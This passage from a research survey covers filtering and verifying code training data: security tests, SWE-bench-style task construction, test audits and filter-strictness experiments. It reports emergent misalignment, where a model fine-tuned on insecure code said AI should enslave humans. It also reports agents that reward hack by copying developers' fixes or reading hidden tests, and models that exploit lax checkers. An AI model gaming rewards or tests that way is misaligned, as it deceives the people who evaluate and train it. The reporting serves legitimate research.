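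Functional tests miss these flaws because they check that a program does what it should in normal use. A vulnerability is something extra that the program does, usually for an input that no honest user would send. The bound from random testing doesn't help either, because an attacker deliberately picks an input unlike the tests.

Some insecure programs return the same values as secure ones, so tests that check only return values can't tell them apart. In one SusVibes task, an agent rewrote the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular web framework. If an account had no usable password, the agent's version returned "wrong password" immediately. The secure version gives the same answer but first does extra work so that every check takes about as long. An attacker who times the agent's version can work out which usernames exist.

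Wu and colleagues found that, across six models, 34% of agents' attempts at memory-safety tasks were both working and secure, compared with 0.7% for tasks where the program might reveal private information. Checking that a position lies inside an array is part of writing careful code, but who may see a customer's address depends on a policy that neither the code nor the request states. A curator reviewing a scraped file lacks that information too.

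Security tests also need checking. Wu and colleagues' experts found that many tests in an existing set searched the source text instead of running an attack, so a program could pass some of them by including the right comment. The experts rewrote the tests and required them to reject vulnerable code that had the fix pasted in as a comment.

Cleaning up the code afterwards is still an unreliable alternative. *SecProbe* (2026) had coding agents find and repair vulnerabilities in 353 tasks, and no combination of model and software fully succeeded in more than 30% of them. Deliberately planted flaws can also pass screening.

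### What insecure training code does to a model

A model trained on insecure code will probably write more of it, and its behavior may also change outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did.

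Two control copies of GPT-4o almost never gave hostile answers to the ordinary questions. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with user requests that gave a good reason for it, such as a class on computer security. So insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect. It seems to matter that the assistant gives the user something harmful without saying so. Another copy, trained to comply with harmful requests, became more willing to help with them but gave far fewer hostile answers to the ordinary questions than the copy trained on insecure code without a good reason.

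Later work found that emergent misalignment doesn't require training on code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, even in a model with half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it.

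These experiments don't show that the flaws left in a filtered scrape would change a model's character. Every example in the main experiment was insecure, whereas a scrape mixes insecure files with many harmless ones. Scraped files also don't appear as an assistant's reply to a trusting user. That changes when a curator turns scraped functions into fine-tuning examples, so security checks are probably more useful at that stage than in pretraining. They are also practical there because there are far fewer examples to check.

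## Testing repository tasks built from issues and fixes

In reinforcement learning on repository tasks, the curator has to filter tasks instead of programs, because the tests determine which of the model's repairs earn a reward.

### From pull requests to tasks

Most collections copy the method of SWE-bench, an evaluation set of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The curator looks for pull requests (proposed code changes) that a project's maintainers accepted, that resolve a reported issue, and that add or change tests. The changes to test files become tests hidden from the model, and the remaining changes become the reference fix. The curator then gives the model the text of the issue and the repository as it was just before the pull request.

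Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this method to build a training set in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They extracted 64,689 candidates from 358 Python projects but finished only 2,438 tasks, from 11 projects, because people had to help set up the environments, which took about 200 hours. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the installation steps instead and collected 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. Its successor, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), covers 20 languages. The researchers started with 29.5 million pull requests, of which about 8.6 million came with tests and about 806,000 also had a linked issue.

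Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, instead added bugs to working repositories. They had a language model rewrite functions badly, or a program delete a loop or change an operator. They kept only the changes that made at least one passing test fail, which was about half. They then gave a model one of the failing tests and had it write an issue describing the problem. The original code serves as the reference fix. The 50,137 tasks cost about $1,360 to make.

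| Collection | Candidates | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 64,689 | 2,438 | 3.8% |
| SWE-rebench | About 450,000 | 21,336 | 4.7% |
| Skywork-SWE, by Zeng and colleagues | 146,568 | 10,169 | 6.9% |
| SWE-Next, by Liang and colleagues | 102,582 | 2,308 | 2.2% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 29.5 million | 32,079 | 0.1% |
| SWE-smith (planted faults) | About 100,000 | 50,137 | 50% |

The share of candidates kept depends on where each team started counting. Most of the dropped candidates had no usable tests or environment, so a low share doesn't mean that a team judged correctness strictly.

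### What the admission check shows

Like Reflection AI, most of these teams admit a task only if its tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference fix. SWE-rebench also requires tests that passed before the fix to still pass after it, and SWE-rebench V2 repeats the runs three times to remove flaky tasks.

The reward *R* for a repair is 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The check establishes that *R* = 0 for the original code and *R* = 1 for the reference fix, but training depends on *R* for all the other repairs a model might write. Because the check covers only one correct program and one wrong one, it gives almost no information about the rates *s* and *f* at which the tests accept correct and wrong programs in general.

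The tests may require details that the issue never mentions, such as a helper function the developer invented or a particular error message, because the developer who wrote them had already seen the fix. In a study of 300 tasks from SWE-rebench V2, researchers found tests that expected such unstated names. They then labelled tasks that had problems of this kind and compared a sample of 60 flagged tasks with 60 clean ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the clean tasks within three attempts and 4% of the flagged ones. The labels came from a language model, and an earlier attempt at automatic labelling was weak. For the first SWE-rebench, a fine-tuned model was 67% accurate at judging whether a task's tests were sound, while always giving the more common answer would have been 56% accurate.

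SWE-smith's planted faults avoid the problem of the unseen fix, but its tasks keep any bugs already in the scraped code. Suppose a date library contains the faulty `is_leap`, and the tool changes the 4 to a 5. A test for 2024 now fails, so the task qualifies. The reference fix is the original `year % 4 == 0`, so a model earns full reward for restoring code that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year.

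### The SWE-Gym audit

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (late November 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured both false rejects and false accepts in SWE-Gym. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted an error only if they could reproduce it by running code.

1. Both models examined every assertion (a line stating what must be true) in the tests that the reference fix makes pass. They judged whether it could reject a correct repair, without knowing how often anyone had solved the task.
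2. If either model flagged an assertion, each wrote a "witness", a repair that follows the issue but differs from the reference fix in the suspect detail.
3. An agent ran the tests on the witness. The task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected it and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue.
4. When the models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's witnesses and debated. This happened on 374 tasks and cleared 171 of them.

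The models judged 2,001 tasks and flagged 1,091 (55%) for having a test that rejects correct fixes. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one upheld the other 128. In about half of the flagged tasks, the test required behaviour that the issue didn't specify. Unstated function names, exact strings and arbitrary design choices were each a factor in about a fifth.

Running the witness proves that the tests reject it, but only a model has judged whether it is a correct repair. Two of the researchers labelled 105 items by hand, without AI help and without seeing the verdicts. They agreed that 33 of the 45 flagged assertions in the sample tested something that neither the issue nor the repository settles. Among 30 unflagged assertions, one researcher found three such cases and the other found one. If roughly a quarter of the verdicts were wrong throughout, the 55% would fall to around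 40%. This correction is rough because the sample wasn't drawn at random from all the verdicts.

For *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) had people label tasks whose pull request doesn't match the issue. Zhang and colleagues found a false reject in 82% of the SWE-Gym tasks whose pull requests those annotators had marked as going beyond the issue, and in 37% of the others. They also added the missing requirement to the issue text of 184 tasks. On the repaired tasks they could compare, Qwen3.5-9B, the model they later trained, succeeded in about two more of its eight attempts on average. On unchanged tasks that they measured again, the average number of successes stayed the same.

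To measure false accepts, they collected 1,854 different repairs by the same model that had passed their tests. Both models judged each repair without seeing the tests or the reference fix. A repair counted as wrong only if both models called it incorrect and a script gave the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the repair. By this rule, 26.1% of the passing repairs were wrong. Another 37.3% were undetermined, because the models disagreed, were unsure, or couldn't produce a working script. The rule catches only repairs that break something that used to work, so it misses incomplete fixes. However, the two human reviewers agreed with only 10 and 12 of the 15 confirmed cases they checked, so the 26.1% may be somewhat high.

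The audit cost at least $1.30 per task, not counting some of the agent runs. A cheaper version might do nearly as well. Claude's first reading of the assertions, done without running any code, matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's matched on 95%.

### A false reject and a false accept

Moto is a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. The issue in one SWE-Gym task, moto-4846, is that removing a nonexistent permission raises no error, whereas Amazon's service raises `ResourceNotFoundException`. The hidden test requires that exception with the exact message "No policy is associated with the given resource.", which isn't in the issue. Both witnesses raised the right exception with a different message and failed. Qwen3.5-9B failed all eight attempts. After the researchers added one line with this message to the issue, it solved the task in seven of eight.

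The false accept comes from pandas-50796, where a repair by the same model passed every hidden test but ignored the `into` argument, which lets a caller choose the type of dictionary returned. The original code and the reference fix both respect this argument. A short script that uses it shows that the repair is wrong, but none of the task's tests checked for this. Six different repairs passed the task's tests, and five of them were wrong.

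### Evaluation sets have the same faults

People have screened evaluation sets much more carefully than training collections, so the kinds of errors left in them probably occur in training collections too. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI chose after 93 developers had reviewed the candidates. Wang, Xu and He read all 500 and found that in 68 (13.6%) the pull request didn't match the issue. In 14 of those tasks, the developers' change, which serves as the reference fix, introduced new bugs, and in another 16 it was incomplete.

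Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined three agents' repairs that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the pull request changed. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the passing repairs failed. They then had a model write tests to distinguish each repair from the reference fix, and 29.6% of the repairs behaved differently. Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, since the issue may allow more than one solution. The researchers read 77 of these repairs and found that 28.6% were certainly incorrect. They estimate that 11% of all passing repairs were wrong, and that this inflated the agents' scores by a little over six percentage points.

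One of their examples is a typical subtle bug. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, wrongly reported "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The developers corrected the test for imaginary numbers. An agent's repair instead skipped the test whenever evaluation was off. Both repairs remove the reported error, but the agent's version also accepts points whose coordinates really are imaginary.

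Stronger tests find more wrong repairs. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to half of the Verified tasks and rejected 19.78% of the passing repairs by the 30 best agents at the time. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. These shares of wrong repairs (11%, 20% and 26%) come from different agents and methods, so their order may not mean much.

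False rejects have also survived human review. Zhang and colleagues cite two 2026 OpenAI posts. In one, OpenAI reports that most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail have tests that may reject valid solutions. In the other, it estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, are broken, even though people had added written requirements to its issues.

### How a wrong reward reaches the model

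Zhang and colleagues used a training method called GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times. Training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. Here are three invented groups of eight attempts.

| What happens | Average reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| All eight repairs are correct, and a bad test rejects them all | 0 | 0 for every attempt |
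| All eight are correct, but only two use the wording that the test requires | 0.25 | +0.75 for those two, −0.25 for the other six |
| Three are correct, two are wrong but pass, and three are wrong and fail | 0.625 | +0.375 for the five that pass, −0.625 for the other three |

The model learns nothing from the first group, which only wastes computing time. In the second, training discourages six correct repairs because of their wording. In the third, training encourages two wrong repairs as strongly as the three correct ones. So a task with a bad test does harm mainly when the model sometimes passes the test.

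The attempts at pandas-53409 are a real group much like the second row. The issue is a request for a warning that an old way of reading data will be removed. It doesn't give the warning's text, but the hidden test passes only with the developers' own sentence. All eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and earned the reward, and four failed only because their wording differed.

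Curators often discard tasks that the model never solves, assuming they are too hard or broken. In a sample of 512 original SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of the 77 never-solved tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes and that the researchers couldn't repair, compared with 20% of the 435 tasks that the model sometimes solved. Because the sometimes-solved group was larger, it contained more of the tasks with such tests (85, compared with 57 in the never-solved group).

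Zhang and colleagues trained on the 512 tasks and counted the groups in which the rewards differed, since only those change the model. Tasks with bad tests produced 482 such groups, of which 21 came from never-solved tasks. Dropping the never-solved tasks would therefore remove 40% of the bad tasks but only about 4% of the groups through which bad tasks can affect training.

Not all 461 groups gave misleading rewards, since a task with one bad assertion can still correctly reward good repairs. To see how often the bad assertions changed the outcome, the researchers removed them and reran the tests on the attempts that had received no reward. They could do this fully for only 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks. On those tasks, 30% of the failed attempts then passed, and 26 of the 49 groups with differing rewards contained at least one such attempt.

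If test errors were random, they would mostly slow training down. If tests accept 90% of correct repairs and 20% of wrong ones, a correct repair earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the model learns from a gap of 0.7 instead of 1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the general rule that random errors multiply this gap by one minus the false-accept rate minus the false-reject rate. Training still favors correct repairs as long as the result is positive.

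Errors in tests are systematic, because a bad assertion rejects the same kind of repair every time. Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied systematic checker errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), using sums of decimal numbers for which they always knew the right answer. When the checker wrongly rejected answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. Even a checker that rejected every English answer only delayed learning, and one model switched to Chinese.

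False accepts were worse. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model's accuracy stalled below its usual level. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the model began writing Python-like code with an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the damage. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, although it produced fewer errors at the start.

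It isn't clear how far Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic results carry over to code. In their experiments, the errors in every problem followed one pattern, so the model could learn it. The unstated requirements in SWE-Gym differ from task to task, and a model can't learn a general way to guess the sentence a developer chose. In repository tasks, false rejects may therefore be harder to avoid than the arithmetic results suggest, and false accepts harder to exploit.

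### What the audit was worth in training

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, three times on each with different random seeds. The original set was a sample of SWE-Gym. The filtered set replaced the original's 77 never-solved tasks with tasks that the model sometimes solved. The audited set had no known bad tests and matched the original's difficulty. The last set was the audited set with extra tests against false accepts. The table gives pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro tasks from repositories that the training tasks didn't use.

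| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 points |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on Verified and 2.7 higher on Pro than models trained on the original ones. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but averaged over the two, every audited run gained more than every original run. The advantage appeared late in training. On a separate set of development tasks, scores with the original data peaked at 52.5% after 30 training steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while scores with the audited data ended at 53.0%.

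The gains are modest and come from only three runs per set. They probably understate what cleaning does for a raw collection, because the researchers had already removed duplicates, vague issues and known defective pull requests from the original pool, and because the two sets shared 314 of their 512 tasks. Only 42 audited tasks had a repaired issue, so most of the benefit must have come from replacing bad tasks with better ones.

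The filter on never-solved tasks didn't help on average. That result depends heavily on one run, which finished 5.7 points below the base model on Pro. Without that run, training on the filtered set would have produced an average gain of 2.3 points, more than the original set but less than the audited set. Training on the filtered set also produced the highest reward, so a curator who chose data by training reward would have picked it.

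Training with extra tests made no detectable difference to the model's repairs. The researchers had scripts that exposed wrong repairs the original tests had accepted, and they turned these into 493 new tests on 143 tasks. The new tests caught about a quarter of the wrongly accepted repairs in a sample from training, and reward on those tasks dropped by about 13 points. But reward dropped by about as much when the researchers applied the new tests to repairs from runs that had trained without them, so the model had barely learned to pass the stricter tests. The benchmarks couldn't reveal a small improvement either, because their own tests accept wrong repairs.

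Good tests against false accepts were hard to write. The researchers kept a test only if it passed on every repair they hadn't confirmed as wrong. On one task from the data-validation library Pydantic, five of seven passing repairs were wrong. Four of the five new tests didn't meet this rule, and the remaining test caught only one of the wrong repairs.

### Larger collections and stronger tests

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found looser tests and larger benefits from tightening them. They combined 21,099 tasks from three collections, including SWE-rebench V2, and 17,861 passed an admission check similar to the usual one. An agent then wrote plausible but wrong repairs from the issue alone and ran the tests on them. On 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong repair earned full reward. The agent rejected another 4,028 tasks because the tests were too strict or tested something else,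 and 926 because the reference fix didn't resolve the issue. It kept 7,500 tasks, after rewriting the issue in 1,233 of them to state what the tests require.

Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the 7,500 good tasks gave better results than training on 7,500 that the agent had rejected, at every point where the researchers compared them. The comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because an ordinary collection would contain a mixture of good and rejected tasks.

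Their experiment with stronger tests is cleaner because only the tests differed. They trained two models on 4,889 of the tasks with loose tests, one using the original tests and the other using strengthened ones. After 200 steps, the model trained with stronger tests solved 59.1% of the Verified tasks, while the other never got above 55.5% in 350 steps.

This seems to contradict the SWE-Gym result, but differences between the experiments could explain it. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for every task, and all of those tasks were known to have loose tests. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the tests for about a quarter of their tasks and still missed most of the false accepts. The models and training methods also differed. However, Liu and colleagues mostly ran each comparison once, and scores in the SWE-Gym runs varied by several points between seeds. Stronger tests probably help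 when the original tests are loose on most tasks, but a single run isn't enough to confirm this.

The training method can matter more than the filtering. Liu and colleagues raised the same model from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified using unmodified tasks and a carefully tuned training method. Cleaning the tasks raised the score further, to 65.0%, but on the first version of SWE-bench Pro the models trained with and without cleaning both scored 38.3%.

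Alibaba's Qwen Team reports a similar pattern in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team had an agent read each task, explore its repository and judge whether the instructions were clear and the tests matched them. Tasks that the team's model never solved were much more often low quality. Training on the tasks the agent approved improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but not on SWE-bench Verified. The agent was good at spotting unclear instructions and noticeably worse at spotting mismatched tests. On a set of tasks labelled by people, its best version approved 87% of the well-matched tasks, but about a quarter of the tasks it approved were mismatched.

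### Repairs that the model looked up

An agent can also earn its reward by copying the developers' fix. The repository's version history may still contain it, and an agent with network access can find the original pull request. Liu and colleagues gave an agent 60 unrestricted attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks and found that it had obtained the fix this way or read the hidden tests in 19 of them. After they removed the later history and blocked the network, they found no such cases, and the agent's success rate fell from 65% to 50%.

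Stronger tests don't help when a model copies an existing fix, because the copied fix is often correct. Even after cleaning the version histories and restricting network access for its own training tasks, the Qwen Team found that its model retrieved solutions in about 4% of attempts. Those attempts succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so the tests were rewarding the behaviour. The team then began monitoring the agent's commands, alongside its task filter. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved without cheating rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

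## How strict to be, judged by the trained model

Researchers can compare filters by training copies of one model on the data each filter keeps, then scoring the copies on the same benchmarks. Several teams have done this since 2024, mostly for fine-tuning, and they disagree about how strict a test-based filter should be.

### Three views

The strict view is that a model should learn only from programs that pass every test. Wei and colleagues followed this rule when they built the SelfCodeAlign data, and NVIDIA still followed it in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). To make its fine-tuning data, NVIDIA had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B write reasoning and code for about 165,000 contest problems. Where a problem had tests, NVIDIA kept only the answers with correct code. The argument for the rule is that fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its examples, so a wrong answer teaches it a mistake.

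*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) argues for a looser rule that keeps programs if they pass most of their tests. They point out that a model often writes the tests as well as the programs, so the data can't contain anything that the test-writing model fails to recognise as correct. Strict filtering then discards hard problems and unusual but valid solutions.

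Others think that filtering by tests isn't worth the loss of data. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) prioritized varied problems over correct solutions after filtering lowered its model's scores. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tried many ways of filtering answers and adopted none. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to change code in repositories, argues that an example is valuable for the skills it demonstrates, such as finding the right part of a codebase, even if the final code isn't fully correct.

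### The Cohere experiments

Gureja and colleagues, mostly at Cohere, fine-tuned the company's Command 7B model many times with nearly the same recipe. Each training set normally had 70,000 synthetic coding examples, a fixed set of 70,000 public contest examples, and a small share of ordinary instruction data. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the synthetic problems, tests and solutions. The runs differed in how the team chose the synthetic examples. Each result averages three runs with different random seeds. The score is pass@1 averaged over six benchmarks with about 3,900 problems, so one point is roughly 39 problems.

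The team first compared three kinds of test suite, keeping only solutions that passed every test. For "minimal" suites, the model received only the problem and wrote at least three tests. For "structured" suites, it also received a solution and the minimal tests, with a target of eight tests that covered more edge cases. For "contrastive" suites, it received several candidate solutions and wrote tests meant to make them fail. A model fine-tuned on data filtered with structured suites scored 3 points higher than one fine-tuned on data filtered with minimal suites. Contrastive suites added another point, bringing the score to 7 points above the model without fine-tuning.

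Structured suites were longer as well as more demanding, so the 3 points don't come from edge cases alone. The model also wrote those suites with access to a solution, which tends to make tests repeat the solution's mistakes, but the extra edge cases apparently helped more than this hurt.

The team varied the number of tests from one to four while keeping the test-writing prompt the same. A second test raised the score by 3 points, but the third and fourth lowered it. To find out why, they had a model rate the difficulty of the surviving problems, and found that each extra test removed a disproportionate number of hard problems.

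Wrong tests can explain this. Suppose a generated test is right 90% of the time for an easy problem and 70% of the time for a hard one. If the errors are independent, a correct solution to the easy problem passes one test 90% of the time and all of four tests 66% of the time. For the hard problem, the figures are 70% and 24%. A correct solution to the hard problem is therefore 78% as likely as one to the easy problem to pass a single test, but only 37% as likely to pass all four.

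The share of hard problems in the training set mattered more than any change the team made to the tests. They built one set with 40% hard, 40% medium and 20% easy problems, and another with the hard and easy shares swapped. The model trained on the harder set scored 6 points higher. To find enough hard examples, the team had to accept solutions that passed only 60% of their tests, so the harder set probably contained more wrong code.

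Using three models instead of one to write the tests raised scores by 3 points in C++ and 1 in Java, but lowered them by 1 in Python and barely changed them in JavaScript.

### Pass thresholds

A filter with pass threshold *τ* keeps a program that passes *k* of its *n* tests if *k*/*n* ≥ *τ*. The strict rule, *τ* = 1, keeps only programs that pass every test.

Gureja and colleagues trained models with thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, using 70,000 synthetic examples each time. Thresholds of 0.6 to 0.8 gave the best results in most languages, and a threshold of 1 consistently did worse.

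The benefit of a lower threshold depended on the tests. On LBPP, a benchmark that people wrote to be harder than similar ones, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.7 reduced the score by half a point with minimal suites, but raised it by one point with structured suites and by less with contrastive suites. LBPP has 633 problems, so half a point is about three problems and one point is about six, which is weak evidence for a sensible idea. Part of the difference may also come from the number of tests. With three tests, both thresholds accept the same programs, because a program that passes two of the three scores 0.67.

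A looser threshold keeps more correct programs when some tests are wrong, but it also lets in subtle bugs. In this example, `is_leap` has eight tests, one of them for 1900, and each expected output independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. The table gives the chance that a filter keeps each of three functions.

| Function | Must pass all 8 tests | Must pass at least 6 of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct leap-year rule | 43% | 96% |
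| `year % 4 == 0`, wrong only for 1900 | 5% | 86% |
| Returns true or false at random | 0.4% | 14% |

The looser filter still rejects most of the useless functions, but it hardly separates the correct function from the subtly wrong one. If 80% of the candidates are correct and 20% have the century bug, the strict filter keeps 35% of all candidates, and about 3% of those it keeps are wrong. The looser filter keeps 94%, and 18% of those are wrong.

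A curator who wants clean data should filter strictly and accept losing some good examples, or improve the tests. But models trained on more loosely filtered data scored better, presumably because losing good and difficult examples hurt them more than the extra bugs did.

### Letting a model choose

The team also replaced the tests with a judge. GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet read several attempts at each problem and picked one it considered correct, without running any code. Training on the chosen attempts worked about as well as filtering with structured test suites and better than filtering with minimal ones.

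Only about a third of each judge's choices matched those of the structured tests, and the two judges made the same choice 49% of the time. Gureja and colleagues take this as a sign that judges notice things that tests miss. It may also mean that the choice among plausible solutions by a strong model makes little difference to the trained model.

### What the experts found

Gureja and colleagues then had people check the tests for 300 Python examples, of which 200 had passed their minimal suites and 100 had failed. Junior coding experts judged whether each suite was correct and complete, and added tests. Two senior experts reviewed and extended the added tests.

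Only 21% of the test suites were correct and complete. Another 53.6% were correct but incomplete, so they could accept wrong programs. Most of the others contained wrong tests, which can reject correct programs.

Of the 100 solutions that the generated tests had rejected, 49% passed the junior experts' tests. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be between about 39% and 59%. Passing an expert's tests doesn't prove that a solution is correct, but if about half of the rejected solutions are correct, the filter discards a lot of good code.

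The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.07 between the generated and expert-written tests, and 0.77 between the junior and senior experts. Restricting the comparison to suites the experts had confirmed as correct raised the first figure only to 0.09, so most of the disagreement comes from missing tests. These figures are for the weakest of the three kinds of suite, and nobody repeated the review for the structured or contrastive ones.

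### Right and wrong answers to the same problems

A test filter also changes which problems remain, so Gureja and colleagues ran one comparison on a fixed set of about 41,000 problems. Each problem had one solution that counted as passing and one that counted as failing. The model trained on the passing solutions scored 3 points higher than the model trained on the failing ones.

The passing solutions passed 85% of their tests on average, and the failing ones passed 5%. A function like `is_leap`, which fails one test in eight, would belong with the passing solutions. The experiment is good evidence that badly broken code makes worse training data, but it doesn't measure the effect of subtle bugs. It also leaves out problems so hard that DeepSeek-V3 never solved them.

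Another result supports keeping imperfect code. The team trained on one, two or five solutions per problem. The chosen solutions passed only about half of their tests on average. Models trained on two or five solutions per problem scored higher than those trained on one, though their training sets were presumably larger.

Wei and colleagues compared passing answers to their SelfCodeAlign tasks with random and failing ones. Only 24% of the random answers passed their tests. CodeQwen1.5-7B scored 65.2% on HumanEval+ after fine-tuning on 15,600 passing answers, compared with 61.6% for random answers and 57.9% for failing ones. Using 1.8 times as many random answers made no difference.

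He, Choi and colleagues used their HardTests suites to sort answers by Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to 4,989 contest problems into passing and failing, with at least one of each per problem. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on one answer per problem and tested it on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. In the table, pass@10 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in ten attempts.

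| Training answers | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| All failing | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Chosen at random | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| All passing | 36.0% | 60.0% |

Training on passing answers gave better results than training on failing ones on both measures. But every fine-tuned model had a lower pass@1 than the original. One point of pass@1 here is about one problem, and training on random answers gave a lower pass@1 than training on failing ones, which makes little sense unless the differences are partly noise.

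### Studies that found no gain

The best-known negative result comes from OpenThoughts, a project to build public training data for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Guha and colleagues started with 45,000 coding questions and answers, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write a unit test for each answer that contained Python. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on two sets of 16,000 examples, one with the failing Python answers removed and one chosen at random.

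| Benchmark | Filtered by tests | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 36.0% | 38.5% |
| CodeElo | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| Codeforces problems | 10.4% | 13.5% |

The model trained on the random examples scored highest on all three benchmarks. The team also tried other filters, such as keeping the shortest or longest answers or asking a model whether the code was correct. For each subject, they generated 63,200 answers and compared training on a filtered half with training on all of them. No filter was clearly better than using every answer, so the team left the answers unfiltered in the final dataset of 1.2 million examples. Filtering the questions helped much more. For code, the best method was to keep the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest.

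In an earlier comparison by the same team, the result changed with the size of the model. They fine-tuned models on an older OpenThoughts dataset, with and without checks that compared maths answers with known results and ran tests on code. The model trained on checked data scored 2.4 points lower on code at 7 billion parameters, but 2.0 points higher at 32 billion. Guha and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and two models of each size are too few to establish a trend.

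OpenCodeReasoning is an NVIDIA dataset of contest problems for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning and Python solutions. Ahmad and colleagues took about 446,000 examples whose problems had tests and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three selections from them.

| Selection | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Solutions that passed | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
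| Solutions that failed | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

A model trained on the failing solutions scored 5.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench than one trained on the passing solutions. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing solutions were for harder problems on average, and concluded that a model can learn from a strong model's failed attempts at hard problems.

Many of the failing solutions may also have been correct. The tests came with CodeContests, and Wang and colleagues found that they reject nearly all correct submissions on thousands of its problems. If those problems are common among the harder ones, the "incorrect" selection contained a lot of correct code.

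### Why the results differ

| Study | What the passing answers competed with | Did filtering change the mix of problems? | Gain from passing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gureja and colleagues | Failing answers | No | +3 points |
| He, Choi and colleagues | Failing answers | No | +2.0 |
| Wei and colleagues | Random answers | Possibly | +3.6 |
| Guha and colleagues | Random answers | Probably | −2.5 |
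| Ahmad and colleagues | Failing answers | Yes | −5.3 |

The benchmarks and models differ, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable, but their direction follows the third column fairly well. Training on correct answers produces a better model when both training sets cover the same problems, but it can produce a worse one when the filter is allowed to discard hard problems. A curator can avoid this by choosing the problems first and then preferring a passing answer for each.

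Whether the training answers include long reasoning probably matters too. Ahmad and colleagues trained on long reasoning traces, as did Guha and colleagues. In a sample from the final OpenThoughts data, the reasoning averaged about 11,600 tokens, while a contest solution is usually a few hundred. The model therefore mostly imitates the reasoning, which can be useful even if the final program has a bug. Wei and colleagues used data without long reasoning, so the program was a much larger part of each example. But He, Choi and colleagues trained on reasoning traces and still saw some benefit from correct ones, so this can't be the whole explanation.

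Test quality also varies. GPT-4o-mini's tests in the OpenThoughts comparison were probably closer to Cohere's minimal suites than to its structured ones, and weak tests reject good answers and let bad ones through. Finally, a filter removes more when most candidates are wrong. Three-quarters of the answers Wei and colleagues sampled failed their tests, so choosing the ones that passed changed the data a great deal.

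### Later evidence

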